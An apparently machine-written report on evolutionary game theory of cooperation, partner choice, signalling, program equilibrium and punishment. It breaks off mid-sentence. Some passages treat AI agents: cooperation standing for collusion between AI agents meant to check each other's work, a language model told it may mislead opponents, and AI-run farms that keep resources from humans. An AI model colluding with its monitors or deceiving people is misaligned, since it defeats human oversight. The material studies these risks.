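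Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, argue that natural populations follow neither order strictly, and propose a rule that mixes the two. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* shows that the effect of structure on cooperation depends on which step payoffs decide, rather than on whether death or birth comes first. Structure can help cooperation when payoffs decide the second step, in which the neighbours of a randomly chosen individual compete, but has no effect when they decide the first, in which the whole population competes. The results for the two orders therefore swap if payoffs affect who dies instead of who reproduces.

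*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* points out that the first row of the table can describe how people learn. A random person decides to change strategy and chooses among the neighbours' strategies in proportion to their success. Someone who also considers their own success is closer to the second row. An observer would need to know which way people learn before using either formula.

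The rule b/c > k also assumes weak selection and a population much larger than k. In simulations with 100 and 500 individuals, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the condition was necessary but not always sufficient. It worked less well on networks where a few individuals had far more neighbours than the rest.

The farmers' games are not donation games, but the rule carries over to them. Under weak selection, cooperation has the advantage over defection if

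σR + S > T + σP,

where σ measures how much the structure favours meetings between players of the same type. For the rule b/c > k, σ works out at (k+1)/(k−1). The running prisoner's dilemma needs σ above 3, which would require fewer than two neighbours, so none of these networks favours cooperation. The running stag hunt needs σ above 2, which farmers around a lake with two neighbours each do reach. Yet defection spread easily around the same lake in Ellison's model. His farmers choose the best reply to their neighbours, while these copy neighbours who have done well, and a cooperator inside a cluster does very well.

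Assortment should also help cooperators in the snowdrift game. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 5, S = 4, T = 6, P = 3), it raises their stable share from 1/2 to 1/2 + r/(1−r), or 75 percent when r is 0.2. But Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that placing players on a lattice often reduces cooperation in snowdrift games. EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of online tutorials, explains that players in this game do best by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so cooperators form thin, branching clusters. *Cooperate with thy neighbour?* (Taylor and Day, 2004) contrasts these with the compact clusters of the prisoner's dilemma, which have fewer members exposed to defectors.

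That finding may not apply very widely. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* found that complex networks increased cooperation in a snowdrift game, a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. The σ condition also predicts that structure helps in the farmers' snowdrift game, but only when the game has a small effect on fitness. Knowing that people deal mainly with their neighbours is therefore not enough to predict whether this helps or hurts cooperation.

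Local competition can also cancel the benefit of assortment. Cooperators who live together help each other, but they may also compete for the same places. Doebeli and Hauert cite work on fig wasps in which intense local competition can prevent cooperation despite potentially strong selection for helping kin. In one life cycle that Van Cleve and Lehmann analyse, each group shrinks to its normal size, N, before anyone leaves. Scaled relatedness, their version of r that accounts for competition, is then −1/(N−1), however rarely individuals move between groups.

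### Leaving a bad partner

Players can also create assortment by leaving partners who defect. Suppose the farmers in the prisoner's dilemma example may change partners after any season. Cooperators always clear their ditches but leave a partner who has not cleared his, and two defectors also separate. Two cooperators stay together with probability 0.9. Everyone without a partner finds a new one at random, without losing any payoff.

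If 70 percent of the farmers cooperate, most cooperators are in lasting pairs, so only 36 percent of the farmers looking for a partner are cooperators. Defectors mostly meet each other and average 4.07, while cooperators average 4.24, although no one retaliates against defectors or recognises them in advance.

This protection fails when defectors are rare, because nearly everyone looking for a partner is then a cooperator. A lone defector finds a new victim every season and earns 6, while cooperators earn 5. In this example, cooperation spreads if it starts above 43 percent, but it stops spreading at 87 percent. If pairs of cooperators last less than about eight seasons on average, cooperation dies out from any starting point.

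As in Enquist and Leimar's model, a delay between partners makes exploitation less profitable. Suppose finding a partner takes one season, during which a farmer lives off the rain and gets 3. A lone defector then alternates between 6 and 3, averaging 4.5 a season. Cooperators whose partnerships last ten seasons on average earn 4.82 a season, so they resist him. If their partnerships last only 2.5 seasons, they search more often and earn 4.43, so he can invade.

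The defector succeeds because his new partners do not know that he has cheated before. He would find fewer victims if cooperators could learn why his last partnership ended, but they would need some way of recognising him. He would also find fewer if the whole community refused to deal with known cheats, but someone would have to enforce that norm.

Players may also be able to avoid the game. Doebeli and Hauert describe a group game in which "loners" take a small fixed income instead of joining in. When most players cooperate, defecting gives the highest payoff. When most defect, staying out is better, and when most stay out, the remaining groups are so small that cooperating becomes worthwhile again. The three types keep replacing each other, and the average payoff settles at the loners' income. Suppose groups have up to five players, each contribution of 1 is tripled and shared equally,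 and loners get 1. Full cooperation would give each player a net payoff of 2, but the average is 1. The option to stay out keeps the population from getting stuck in mutual defection, but doesn't let it keep the gains from cooperation. In the spatial version, players usually do somewhat better than loners.

### Estimating assortment from observed meetings

Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation*, models populations in which cooperators are more likely than defectors to meet a cooperator. The difference between the two probabilities is r, so an observer has to record the partners of both types. Suppose the records of a valley look like this:

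| | Meetings with cooperators | Meetings with defectors | Share with cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Defectors | 40 | 60 | 40% |

Here r is 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4. Cooperators average 4.0 and defectors 4.2, so cooperation is declining. At this r, cooperation spreads only if cooperators make up at least 83 percent of the population, and they make up only two-thirds. Someone who looked only at the cooperators could mistake r for 0.8 and wrongly conclude that cooperation would spread from any starting share.

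The more common error is to measure r once and treat it as a fixed property of the population. In the example where farmers can leave their partners, r is 0.49 when 70 percent cooperate. If r stayed at that value, the formula would predict that cooperation takes over completely. But r falls to 0.39 by the time 87 percent cooperate, and cooperation stops spreading there. If defectors became even rarer, r would approach zero, because each defector could always move on to another cooperator.

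Exploiters may also evolve to move further than their victims. Doebeli and Hauert cite a model by Koella (2000) in which the distances over which individuals disperse and interact can evolve. Defectors came to disperse and interact over long distances, while cooperators did not. Cooperation still persisted, but knowing who lives near whom would be little help in predicting whom the defectors will meet next.

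Following newly arrived defectors is a better way to judge whether a cooperative population can resist invasion than averaging over long-standing residents. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, a newcomer who always defects earns more than the 5 that cooperators earn if more than two-thirds of his partners cooperate. The count of his cooperating partners should continue after his first partners leave, since his later partners show whether their leaving lowered his payoff.

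## Recognising cooperators by signals or by reading their code

A farmer who could recognise defectors in advance would not lose a season's work before leaving them. Suppose everyone in the valley is idle, and a few newcomers arrive wearing green hats, which nobody has worn before. They clear their ditches only for others in green hats. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, called this a secret handshake. If a game has several ESSs with different payoffs, a mutant of this kind can destroy any ESS with a lower payoff than another, provided that signalling does not reduce the mutant's own payoff.

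### How a handshake spreads

In the stag hunt example, the newcomers get 3 from idle residents and 5 from each other. If they make up a share h of the population, they average 3 + 2h, while the residents average 3. Cooperators without a signal needed 75 percent of the population to gain ground, but with a signal they can do so from any share. Their advantage is very small at first because they rarely meet each other.

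A mimic wears the hat but leaves his ditch uncleared. If mimics make up a share m, the average payoffs in the stag hunt are:

- cooperators in hats: 3 + 2h − 3m
- mimics: 3 + h
- residents without hats: 3

Mimics do better than the residents, but worse than the cooperators as long as cooperators make up more than 75 percent of the people in hats. This is the same threshold as before, but it now applies to a group that may be tiny. Seven cooperators and one mimic can take over a valley of thousands, while four cooperators and two mimics cannot.

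The mimics gain from a false promise, which is why Aumann doubted that talk can create trust. But the handshake works as long as most of the people who use it cooperate, whether or not anyone finds the signal credible in advance.

The handshake also invades a population of defectors in the running prisoner's dilemma. Raising T to 6 makes no difference at this stage, since nobody is yet exploiting a cooperator. But a mimic now gets 6 from each cooperator in a hat and averages 3 + 3h, which is more than the cooperators earn whatever the values of h and m. Mimics therefore replace the cooperators, and the hat no longer identifies a cooperator. Cooperation can return only if newcomers find another signal.

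How much cooperation this produces depends on how quickly mimics follow each new signal. The table uses the earlier fixation formula with a selection intensity of 0.1. It assumes that newcomers with an unused signal appear in an idle valley at the same low rate as mimics appear in a cooperative one, and that there are no other mutants.

| Game and population | Time spent cooperating without signals | Time spent cooperating with handshakes and mimics |
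|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, 10 farmers | 25% | 49% |
| Stag hunt, 200 farmers | Almost none | 90% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 10 farmers | 14% | 40% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 200 farmers | Almost none | 23% |

In the stag hunt, a larger population protects handshakes better, because a mimic needs luck to pass the tipping point and is less likely to get it when the population is large. The prisoner's dilemma has no tipping point, and a larger population makes a mimic less likely to lose its advantage to chance.

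### What cheap talk needs

Economists call messages cheap talk if sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff or commit anyone to anything. Kim and Sobel (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, added a round of such messages to two-player games and let players revise their strategies from time to time. They found that if the players' interests do not conflict, only the efficient outcome is stable. Our stag hunt example meets this condition, since both farmers get their highest possible payoff from mutual cooperation. Our prisoner's dilemma example does not, because each farmer gets the highest payoff, 6, by defecting while the other cooperates.

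The result also needs a message that defectors are not using. If idle farmers wear hats of every colour, a newcomer who cooperates with green hats mostly meets idle farmers in green hats and gets 0 from them. Kim and Sobel's revision rule deals with this by admitting any strategy that does at least as well as the worst performer in the population. Idle farmers earn 3 whatever they wear, so hat colours can drift until one falls out of use, and a handshake can then start. If the rule admitted only strategies that earn more, this drift would stop and the idle valley could last.

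For games in general, Kim and Sobel found that many different payoffs are usually stable, and that every efficient payoff keeps recurring. The prisoner's dilemma above illustrates how a good outcome can recur without lasting. Cheap talk is therefore a good reason to expect cooperation in a stag hunt, if the population has enough time and messages, but not to expect lasting cooperation where a mimic earns more than the people he copies.

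### When the signal is the strategy

Mimicry works because a defector can display the same signal as a cooperator. It would fail if the strategy itself served as the signal, because a player would then have to be a cooperator to look like one. This is possible for computer programs, which can read each other's code before acting.

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and then cooperates or defects. The pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the "program" could also be a company's bylaws or a government's constitution, as long as the other side can read it.

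Tennenholtz's example program, which Duclaux and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In this report's prisoner's dilemma, two CliqueBots get 5 each. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, which it could not otherwise be in this game.

CliqueBot is also an ESS, unlike any pure strategy in the repeated game without mistakes. It defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even if the difference has no effect on behaviour, so no mutant can match its payoff and indirect invasion cannot begin. It can also enter a population of defectors, for the same reason that the farmers in hats can.

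This strictness makes the strategy fragile. Two versions that differ by one space defect against each other. If a population contains ten equally common versions, a player meets his own version a tenth of the time and averages a payoff of 3.2, barely more than defectors get. A player who corrects an error or makes an improvement loses his partners. If two versions compete, the more common one wins, whatever its merits. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes this fragility as a serious obstacle to cooperation between players who have not coordinated extensively beforehand.

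In a looser test of similarity, the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote two programs separately in each of ten runs, with instructions to look for signs of similarity in the other program's code. The programs then played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves, including 305 of the 306 that followed mutual cooperation. Recognising similarity may not explain these figures, because the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat, which could have produced much the same results without any reading of code.

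### Cooperating on proof

A program can avoid CliqueBot's problem by checking what the other program will do instead of how it is written. Mihály Bárász and colleagues developed this approach in 2014 with programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other. In 2022 Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied versions that limit the length of the proofs. Their best-known example is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, no longer than some limit k, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

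No program can exploit DupocBot as long as the proof system proves only true statements. If DupocBot cooperates, it has found a proof that its partner cooperates, so the partner does too. A constant defector always gets P against it.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This condition might seem to lead to an endless regress and therefore to mutual defection. The argument that they cooperate uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, and it runs as follows.

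1. Take the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot".
2. If this sentence has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, so the sentence will be true.
3. The proof system can itself prove step 2, that is, that the sentence is true if it has such a proof.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence.
5. The proof therefore exists, and both copies find it and cooperate.

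Critch proved in 2019 that a version of the theorem holds for proofs of limited length, provided k is large enough.

Intuition is a poor guide to programs of this kind. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though its rule, "cooperate unless proof of defection", is more trusting. The same argument applies with the two actions exchanged, so each copy finds a proof that the other will defect.

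Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of how DupocBot and CupodBot act against each other, for their proof system. They observed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Since the two programs are identical apart from that swap, they must take opposite actions. No program can exploit DupocBot, so DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate. They also showed that a program from the 2022 paper, which Critch and colleagues expected to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, defects against everyone.

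### Eight programs in one population

Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics to find out which of eight programs would spread in a population. Their payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. Adding 3 to each gives 6, 5, 3 and 2, which is the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report with S raised from 0 to 2.

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
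| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what its opponent would do to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what its opponent would do to DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
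| DupocBot | Defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects |

TitForTatBot differs from tit for tat in the repeated game. It plays only one round and works out its reply by simulating its opponent.

The equilibria fall into three groups. Everyone cooperates and gets a payoff of 2 in the first group, while everyone defects and gets 0 in the second. The third group contains a single equilibrium, a mixture of CooperateBot, OBot and EBot in which both players cooperate in 11 of every 18 meetings and the average payoff is 1.5.

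Duclaux and colleagues then drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every mixture of the eight programs equally likely. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived in 955 of them.

DupocBot and DefectBot each get 0 when they meet, while two DupocBots get 2 each, so DupocBot gains on DefectBot from any starting share. Tit for tat needed a minimum share because it loses the first round to a defector.

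### Why the surviving mixture is less secure

CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all cooperate with each other, so each gets 2 and selection favours none of them. They treat invaders differently. Let c be the share of CooperateBot in such a mixture and t the share of TitForTatBot. A lone DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from the others, so it averages 3c and can invade if c is above 2/3. A lone OBot exploits TitForTatBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, so it averages 2c + 3t and can invade if this is more than 2.

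If neither can invade, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot together make up at most 8/9 of the population. The rest, at least 1/9, must be DupocBot, and Duclaux and colleagues found this same minimum in every fully cooperative equilibrium. A population of only DupocBot is much safer, because none of the eight programs can earn more against DupocBot than DupocBot earns against itself.

Random drift can therefore make an indirect invasion possible, as it does for tit for tat. Suppose drift has produced a population of 90 percent CooperateBot and 10 percent DupocBot when a few DefectBots arrive. Under the replicator equation, DefectBots grow to about 65 percent of the population. By then they have displaced most of the CooperateBots they exploit, so they die out, leaving about 90 percent DupocBot and 10 percent CooperateBot. Cooperation recovers because some DupocBots survived. In a small population,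 they could already have disappeared by chance, and defection would then last until another program of this kind arrived.

The simulations of Duclaux and colleagues had no mutation or random drift, and each population started with some of every program. They support the claim that proof-based cooperators spread from mixed populations, but they did not test whether a cooperative population stays cooperative for long when newcomers keep arriving.

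### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The choice of programs also matters. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten programs, adding two "trolls". One of them, DupocTrollBot, cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. This helps defectors, because DefectBot gets 3 from the troll while DupocBot gets 0. Of the 1,000 populations, 975 reached full cooperation and 23 were still near full defection when the simulation ended.

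DupocBot had become so rare in those populations that it almost never met a copy of itself, which was the only way it could earn more than the defectors. When Duclaux and colleagues added two more proof-based programs, every population reached full cooperation again. One of the two treats the original eight programs exactly as DupocBot does, but the troll does not target it.

A population with one kind of proof-based cooperator is therefore easier to disrupt than one with several. Nobody knows which programs would appear in a real population, so the 97.5 and 100 percent figures are not probabilities that cooperation will win.

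Another assumption concerns the length of proofs. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which it does only because its search for a proof fails. To find out that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot would therefore have to prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an open question in logic about how long a proof a system needs to show that none of its own proofs up to a given length leads to a contradiction. The outcome of DupocBot's meeting with EBot depends on the same question.

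Duclaux and colleagues assumed for their main results that no such short proof exists, so DupocBot defects in both cases. If one does exist, both pairs cooperate and there are five groups of equilibria instead of three. In that case, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, and the other 41 are still defecting at the end. The main conclusion for fully readable programs therefore holds under either assumption, but it is somewhat weaker if the proof exists.

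A computer could in principle search every proof of up to k symbols, but the search would take far too long. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved what each pair of programs would do, instead of running them, and verified the results with proof-checking software. For some pairs, they showed only that the outcome holds once k is large enough, without calculating how large. In practice, a cooperator would have to rely on faster tests, which a defector may be able to pass.

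### When players can see only part of the code

Players rarely have full access to each other's code, so Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to programs that have only partial information about their opponents. They proved that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, pure equilibria (those without randomising) produce only the same outcomes as in the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. The green hat fails for the same reason, since a farmer can keep wearing it and stop clearing his ditch.

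Most cases lie somewhere in between, with defectors who sometimes pass as cooperators. Suppose recognisers always recognise each other, but mistake a defector for one of their own with probability q. In the running prisoner's dilemma, with a share x of recognisers, the average payoffs are:

- recognisers: 5x + 3(1−q)(1−x)
- defectors: (3 + 3q)x + 3(1−x)

The recognisers' advantage is 2x − 3q, so even rare mistakes turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which recognisers spread only if x is above 3q/2.

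| Chance that a defector passes as a cooperator (q) | Recognisers needed in the prisoner's dilemma | Recognisers needed in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any share | Any share |
| 10% | 15% | 14% |
| 25% | 38% | 30% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 75% | They cannot spread | 64% |
| 100% | They cannot spread | 75% |

Recognition can be reliable enough to keep defectors out of an established population but too unreliable to start cooperation. If q is 0.5, a lone defector among recognisers averages a payoff of 4.5 and fails to invade, but recognisers would have to make up three-quarters of the population to displace defectors.

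In Duclaux and colleagues' model, each program receives a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs it is facing. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, which they call its caution. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. The information is either behavioural, which makes programs hard to tell apart if they act alike towards the other programs, or syntactic, which does so if their code is similar.

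For each level of caution from 0.5 up, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a certain level of transparency and remained one at every higher level.

| Caution (α) | Transparency needed, behavioural information | Transparency needed, syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

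The change was abrupt. With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation was possible and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of behavioural transparency, where they cycled between programs and both players cooperated in about a fifth of meetings.

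More cautious programs need more information before they cooperate. Fairly trusting programs can cooperate at lower transparency when their code is similar than when their behaviour is similar, while the reverse is true of cautious programs.

These thresholds are less robust than the results for full transparency, and they all depend on the assumption about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it can also appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency rises and then return. The threshold values apply only to these eight programs. For designers of real systems, the useful finding is that a small change in what players can observe may have no effect or may change the outcome completely.

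Whether more cooperation is desirable depends on who is cooperating. Mutual cooperation is better for both players, but Duclaux and colleagues use it to represent collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work.

### Programs written by language models

Theorists wrote the programs discussed so far to illustrate particular ideas. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instead had language models write programs. They first tested whether models could understand such code by having them predict whether each of 239 existing strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent when they also replaced nearly all other names.

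These models were available in 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the test leaves out the hardest part of recognition, which is detecting strategies written to look more cooperative than they are. The strategies in the test came from a public library, and their writers had no reason to disguise them.

In the main experiments, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs under one of three instructions, all of which told it to maximise its score. One added only that it should be efficient and defend itself, another told it to cooperate wherever possible and avoid deception, and the third allowed it to mislead its opponent. Each program could read its opponent's current code while playing a ten-round game. After each game, the model received the opponent's code and the results and wrote a new program. Each pairing played ten such games, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the whole process ten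 times.

They used two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma (with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied evolution by putting each instruction's average payoff against each of the others into the replicator equation. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs came from 50-round games. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximising type took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the choice between those two instructions resembles a stag hunt.

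It is doubtful that reading code protected the cooperative type. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and many became variants of tit for tat that responded to their opponent's past moves. The model could adapt to an opponent by rewriting its own program between games, so the program had less need to analyse the opponent's code during play. Repetition may therefore explain the cooperation as well as transparency does. Repeating the experiment without letting programs see each other's code would help to separate the two explanations.

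The evolving types in this analysis are also instructions, not programs. An instruction to maximise one's score can produce a program that cooperates, so the success of that type in the Coin Game does not mean defection won. The averages combine programs that may differ greatly, and a few could be much easier to invade than the average suggests. Testing stability in the sense used here would require a population of identical programs and a model that reads their code and writes invaders, to measure whether any invader earns more than the residents earn from each other.

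## Enforcing cooperation and paying for enforcement

A farmer who knows that his neighbour defects can still ignore it, and responding may leave him worse off. Suppose that some farmers in the running prisoner's dilemma always clear their ditches and also punish defectors. When a punisher meets a defector, he gives up 1 to damage the defector's sluice, which lowers the defector's payoff by 3. Defectors then get 3 from punishers instead of 6, while punishers get 5 from each other, so a rare defector can no longer invade. But a punisher who meets a defector gets −1, so punishers lose ground to defectors if they make up less than two-thirds of the population. Punishment has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with an invasion barrier of 1/3.

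### Second-order free riders

A farmer who clears his ditch but never punishes does as well as a punisher against everyone except defectors, against whom he earns 0 and a punisher earns −1. Henrich and Boyd call such people second-order free riders because they cooperate in the main activity but cheat when it is time to punish. If defectors make up a share d of the population, second-order free riders earn d more than punishers. Once second-order free riders exceed two-thirds of an otherwise punishing population, a lone defector averages more than 5 and can invade.

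A small, steady supply of defectors helped protect tit for tat from unconditional cooperators, but it speeds the decline of punishers, who lose more to defectors than second-order free riders do. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) reports the opposite effect in a model that combines punishment with reciprocity. Some defectors persist in that model and keep out other free riders by competing with them.

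One response is to punish people who fail to punish. Robert Axelrod simulated this in 1986 as the "metanorms game", described in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*. But someone who punishes defectors and not non-punishers avoids the burden of the second kind of punishment, so the free-rider problem recurs among the punishers. In that analysis, evolution reduces the willingness to punish non-punishers unless the modeller ties it to the willingness to punish defectors, as Axelrod did. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt his simulations and could get the opposite results by running them longer or changing some parameters slightly.

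Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, argued that competition between groups can sustain punishment. In the farmers' game without punishment, a cooperator earns at least 1 less than a defector, however rare defectors are. A punisher earns only d less than a second-order free rider, or 0.01 less if 1 percent of the group defects. When defectors are rare, selection against punishers within a group is therefore so weak that competition between groups can outweigh it, provided that more cooperative groups tend to replace less cooperative ones. Earlier models had found altruistic cooperation among non-relatives to be stable only in small groups, but Boyd and colleagues concluded that punishment could sustain it in large ones.

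This works only while defectors are rare. If half the group defects, punishers are 0.5 behind, and the norm is unlikely to recover without help from outside the group. The competition between groups also has to favour the right norm, since fines can sustain any custom, including a harmful one. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* relies on such competition to explain why lasting norms tend to be useful.

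*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* gives a rival explanation, in which punishers benefit because the free riders they punish start cooperating. If damaging a neighbour's sluice leads him to clear his ditch next season, the punisher gets 5 that season instead of 0, which is more than he lost by punishing. But others who deal with the same neighbour also gain, without having punished him. Henrich and Boyd note that such private benefits may let punishment increase at first but cannot take it beyond a modest frequency.

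### Refusing to deal

Excluding defectors can benefit the player who does it. In the earlier group game with loners, up to five players shared a pot worth three times their contributions. A lone contributor of 1 among four free riders gets back 0.6, so he loses 0.4. If he can exclude the other four at a cost of 0.25 each, he keeps the whole 3 and comes out 1 ahead, while they get nothing. A lone punisher would lose the 0.4 and also pay to fine the free riders.

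*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) found that exclusion can also overcome second-order free riding, even if excluding others lowers the excluder's own payoff and sometimes fails. This result does not depend on relatedness, repetition, reputation or group selection. *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2017) found that when exclusion and punishment compete, exclusion always does better than the corresponding kind of punishment, whether individuals act on their own or contribute to a common pool that acts for them. Individual exclusion also did better than pooled exclusion, except when excluders shut out second-order free riders too.

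Exclusion is less attractive when the excluder needs a partner to produce anything. A merchant who turns away a dishonest supplier may have nothing to sell that day.

### A norm that benefits outsiders

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies exclusion when both sides lose a trade each time one refuses, and when the people who benefit from cooperation are outside the population. The model is a population of farms run by AI agents, half growing barley and half growing hops. Each round, a barley farm meets a hops farm. If both agree to trade, each gets one unit of beer, sends a share s of it to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die each round, and the survivors win the vacant places with probabilities proportional to their investment. Each new farm inherits the rules of the farm that won its place.

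A selfish farm sends humans nothing and expands at a rate of 1, while a farm that sends them half expands at 0.5. Selfish farms therefore outgrow sharing farms, and humans lose. The selfish farms do not exploit the sharing ones, since a sharing farm gets the same from any partner that will trade with it. Chassang points out that this makes the problem harder than the one Boyd and colleagues studied. Cooperation helped their groups compete, but sharing with humans slows the growth of the whole group that shares.

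Each farm has a constitution, a set of commitments that its partner can see before trading:

- Level 0: share with humans.
- Level 1: trade only with farms that share.
- Level 2: trade only with farms that have the level 1 commitment, and so on up to some finite level.
- Recursive: trade only with farms whose commitments are at least as strict as one's own, including this one.

A farm refuses to trade if its partner breaks any of its requirements.

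If farms share unconditionally, a mutant that stops sharing keeps all its partners and expands faster. With level 1 in place, such a mutant finds no partners. But another mutant can keep sharing and drop level 1. The residents check only whether it shares, so they trade with it, and it expands as fast as they do. Such mutants are second-order free riders, and they can spread by chance. Once they make up more than 1−s of the population, a selfish farm does better than everyone else.

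Level 2 would expose the farms that drop level 1, but not the ones that drop level 2. Chassang proves that any finite chain has the same gap. No resident checks for the highest commitment in use, so a farm that drops it loses no partners and may gain some. His definition of stability requires the population to return to its original state, and in this case it does not. A population of selfish farms does return, because a farm that shares expands at no more than 1−s among them and a farm that refuses selfish partners barely trades.

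Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested a level 2 rule. He wrote nine strategies in plain language, and a language model read each pair and decided whether one player would split a sum with the other or keep it all. One strategy withheld money from exploiters and from anyone who gave to them. Glass proves that when this strategy is present, unconditional givers do worse than conditional cooperators, even after the defectors have died out. By Chassang's argument, though, nothing maintains this rule either, because once no unconditional givers are left, a player who stops checking for them earns just as much.

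Another of Glass's strategies protected unconditional givers by treating each player as that player would treat an unconditional giver. It therefore withheld money from the level 2 strategy, which withheld money from it in return. Followers of two different norms can thus punish each other even though both norms support cooperation.

The recursive commitment stops the unravelling because a farm that drops any commitment, including the recursive one, violates it. Chassang calls farms with the full set altruistic norm enforcers. In a population of norm enforcers, the rule works much like CliqueBot, the program that cooperated only with exact copies of itself. If mutants make up a share ε of the population, norm enforcers expand at (1−s)(1−ε), while mutants can trade only with each other and expand at ε or less. The residents therefore recover if ε is below

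(1−s)/(2−s),

which is 1/3 when farms send half their beer to humans.

### Why a stable rule can still lose

The four payoffs between norm enforcers and selfish farms are R = 1−s, S = 0, T = 0 and P = 1. The general formula for the barrier of a stag hunt gives the same (1−s)/(2−s). Unlike in the farmers' stag hunt, however, the farms do better when all of them are selfish. Selfishness is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant for them, so even the imitation rules that rescued cooperation in the stag hunt would work against sharing here.

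Chassang models the long run as a Moran process in which mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions. A single selfish farm takes over a population of N−1 norm enforcers with probability (2−s)^−(N−1). A single norm enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability [(1−s)/(2−s)]^(N−1). With s = 0.5 and ten farms, these chances are 2.6 percent and 0.005 percent. Both are below a neutral newcomer's 10 percent chance, so selection opposes both kinds of newcomer. It opposes norm enforcers far more strongly because, when they are rare, they refuse nearly every trade and then give away half of what little they produce.

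As mutations become very rare, the share of time that norm enforcement prevails approaches

(1−s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1−s)^(N−1)].

| Share of beer sent to humans (s) | Invasion barrier | Long-run share, 10 farms | Long-run share, 50 farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 48% | 38% |
| 10% | 47% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 33% | 0.2% | Almost none |

A rule that requires 10 percent has nearly the same barrier as one that requires 1 percent, but with 50 farms the 10 percent rule almost disappears in the long run. For any positive s, the rule's long-run share falls towards zero as the population grows.

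### Enforcing only from a position of strength

Norm enforcers do badly because they share and turn away trading partners even when most farms are selfish. Chassang's alternative is a pragmatic norm enforcer, whose behaviour depends on the proportion p of farms that follow the same rule. Below a threshold p_E, it trades with everyone and shares nothing, as a selfish farm does. From p_E upwards, it trades only with other pragmatic norm enforcers. It starts sharing at a second threshold, p_L, and shares more as p rises, reaching the full share s at a third threshold.

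He proves that this rule prevails at least half the time in the long run, for any population size, if

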